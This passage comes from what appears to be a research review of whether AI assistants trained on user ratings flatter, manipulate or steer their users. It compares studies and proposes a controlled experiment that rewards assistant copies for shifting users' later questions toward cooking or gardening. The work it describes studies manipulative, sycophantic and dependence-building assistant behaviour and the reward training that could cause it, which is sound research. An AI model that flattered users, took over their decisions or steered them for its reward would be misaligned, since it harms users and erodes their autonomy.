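Cases of regret often involved messages that the assistant had written for users to send to a partner or relative. Users later said things like "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and kept believing them. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

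Sharma and colleagues think the rates of actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to the same conversation to say so. But the rates could also be too high. Actions against a user's values appeared in about one conversation in 5,500, so if a rater wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, those errors would make up more than half of those cases. The raters' scores were usually within one level of human judgements on a four-level scale, but that level of agreement doesn't rule out such rare errors.

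The study also found that, among conversations users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. An assistant trained on such ratings could therefore learn to take over people's decisions. The study doesn't show that Claude learned this way, and it had no comparison group to show what the same people would have done without an assistant. Conversations with these risks also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people who leave ratings may have changed.

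### Explanations that do not require shaping

The table sorts the evidence by the three conditions.

| Study | Did later choices or attitudes change? | Did the training signal rise? | Did the behaviour come from later reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Slightly, over three weeks | Not tested, though users preferred flattery | No, researchers gave instructions |
| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | Intentions did | Not tested | No, researchers gave instructions |
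| *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* | Preferred confidant did | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* | Attachment persisted | Not tested | No, researchers set the style |
| *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* | Yes, when people stopped using AI | Not tested | Not tested |
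| *Living with AI Companions* | Cause unclear | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Yes, with a third or more left after a month | Yes, attitude change was the signal | Only within one conversation |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Yes, but little remained after months | No such training | No, researchers gave instructions |
| OpenAI | Not reported | Probably, since trial users liked it | No, from ratings of single replies |
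| Han and colleagues | Not reported | Yes | No, from reactions to single replies |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of it in rare cases | Risky conversations got more approval | Not tested |

When an assistant flatters people or makes them rely on it, there are at least three possible explanations besides shaping. One is that the assistant is imitating human text. People comfort their friends and salespeople flatter customers, and a language model learns from records of both. Ibrahim and colleagues had to strip validation from their neutral assistant's replies because the model, GPT-4o, tended to flatter without being told to. But GPT-4o had also been through reward training, so this doesn't show which part of its training was responsible. Imitation poorly explains the 2025 gains in persuasion, because copying successful conversations added almost nothing, while selection by predicted attitude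 change added much more.

Reward for immediate approval better explains both why GPT-4o became more agreeable after OpenAI added thumbs ratings and why Meta's assistant said goodbye more often. This explanation also doesn't require users to have changed. Someone who has always left a heart on a warm farewell will leave more hearts if the assistant says warm farewells more often.

Users may also choose the assistant they prefer. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try the flattering, neutral and challenging assistants without labels, for three exchanges each. When the participants then chose one to continue with, 54.6 per cent picked the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. If people are free to switch, a flattering assistant can gain users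 and good ratings without changing anyone. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, users often asked for the verdicts and scripts they received.

Random assignment rules out only the last of these three explanations for differences between groups in a trial, because it shows how an assistant affects people but not how the assistant came to behave that way. Researchers have to vary the training to find that out.

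### An experiment that would separate them

One approach would be to reward an assistant for a harmless change in its users that could only appear in later visits. For example, a developer could add a small bonus whenever a user opens a visit with a question about cooking. The user writes that question before the assistant replies, so no reply can earn the bonus during the same visit. Training a copy of the assistant on the sum of rewards over many visits would reward it for steering users towards cooking, while training a copy on each visit separately would not. The first copy might end an answer about a trip to Portugal by mentioning a local dish, and earn the bonus if the user opens a later visit by asking for the recipe.

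The developer would train other copies in the same two ways, but with the bonus for questions about gardening. Real users would have to agree to take part, and the developer would assign them to copies at random. After training, the developer would freeze the copies and assign new users to them for several weeks. Everyone in this second group, including people who had stopped using their copy, would then be paid to use one ordinary assistant for two weeks.

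If the long-horizon copies had shaped people, those who had used the cooking version would ask about cooking more often in the final fortnight than those who had used the gardening version. The two myopic versions would leave no such difference. Neither imitation nor immediate approval would explain why the topic of a bonus on later visits mattered. Users' own preferences couldn't explain the difference either, because the final fortnight includes those who left and gives everyone the same assistant.

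The developer would need several training runs of each kind, since a habit might arise by chance in a single run. The developer would also have to fix the length of training beforehand and avoid keeping whichever copies earned the most bonuses, because that would indirectly give the myopic copies a longer horizon. A trial run with simulated users could check that the long-horizon learner can discover the tactic. Without that check, a null result with people might only mean that the learner had failed to discover it.

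A large service would have enough users to run the final test. If 5 per cent of people would normally open with a question about cooking, detecting a rise to 6 per cent would take about 8,200 users per group, counting one opening question each, with a one-in-five chance of missing the effect. The training phase would need many more users.

Two existing designs suggest additions. *Tailored to you* (2026) gave people relationship advice over five days from one of three chatbots: one with no memory, one with summaries of earlier sessions, and one with their answers to an initial survey. Adding memory to half of the copies would show whether an assistant has to know a person's history to steer them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), each person made some decisions without a chat, some after an ordinary chat and some after a more flattering one. Adding similar tasks at the end of the fortnight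 would show whether any change in the questions people ask extended to the decisions they make.
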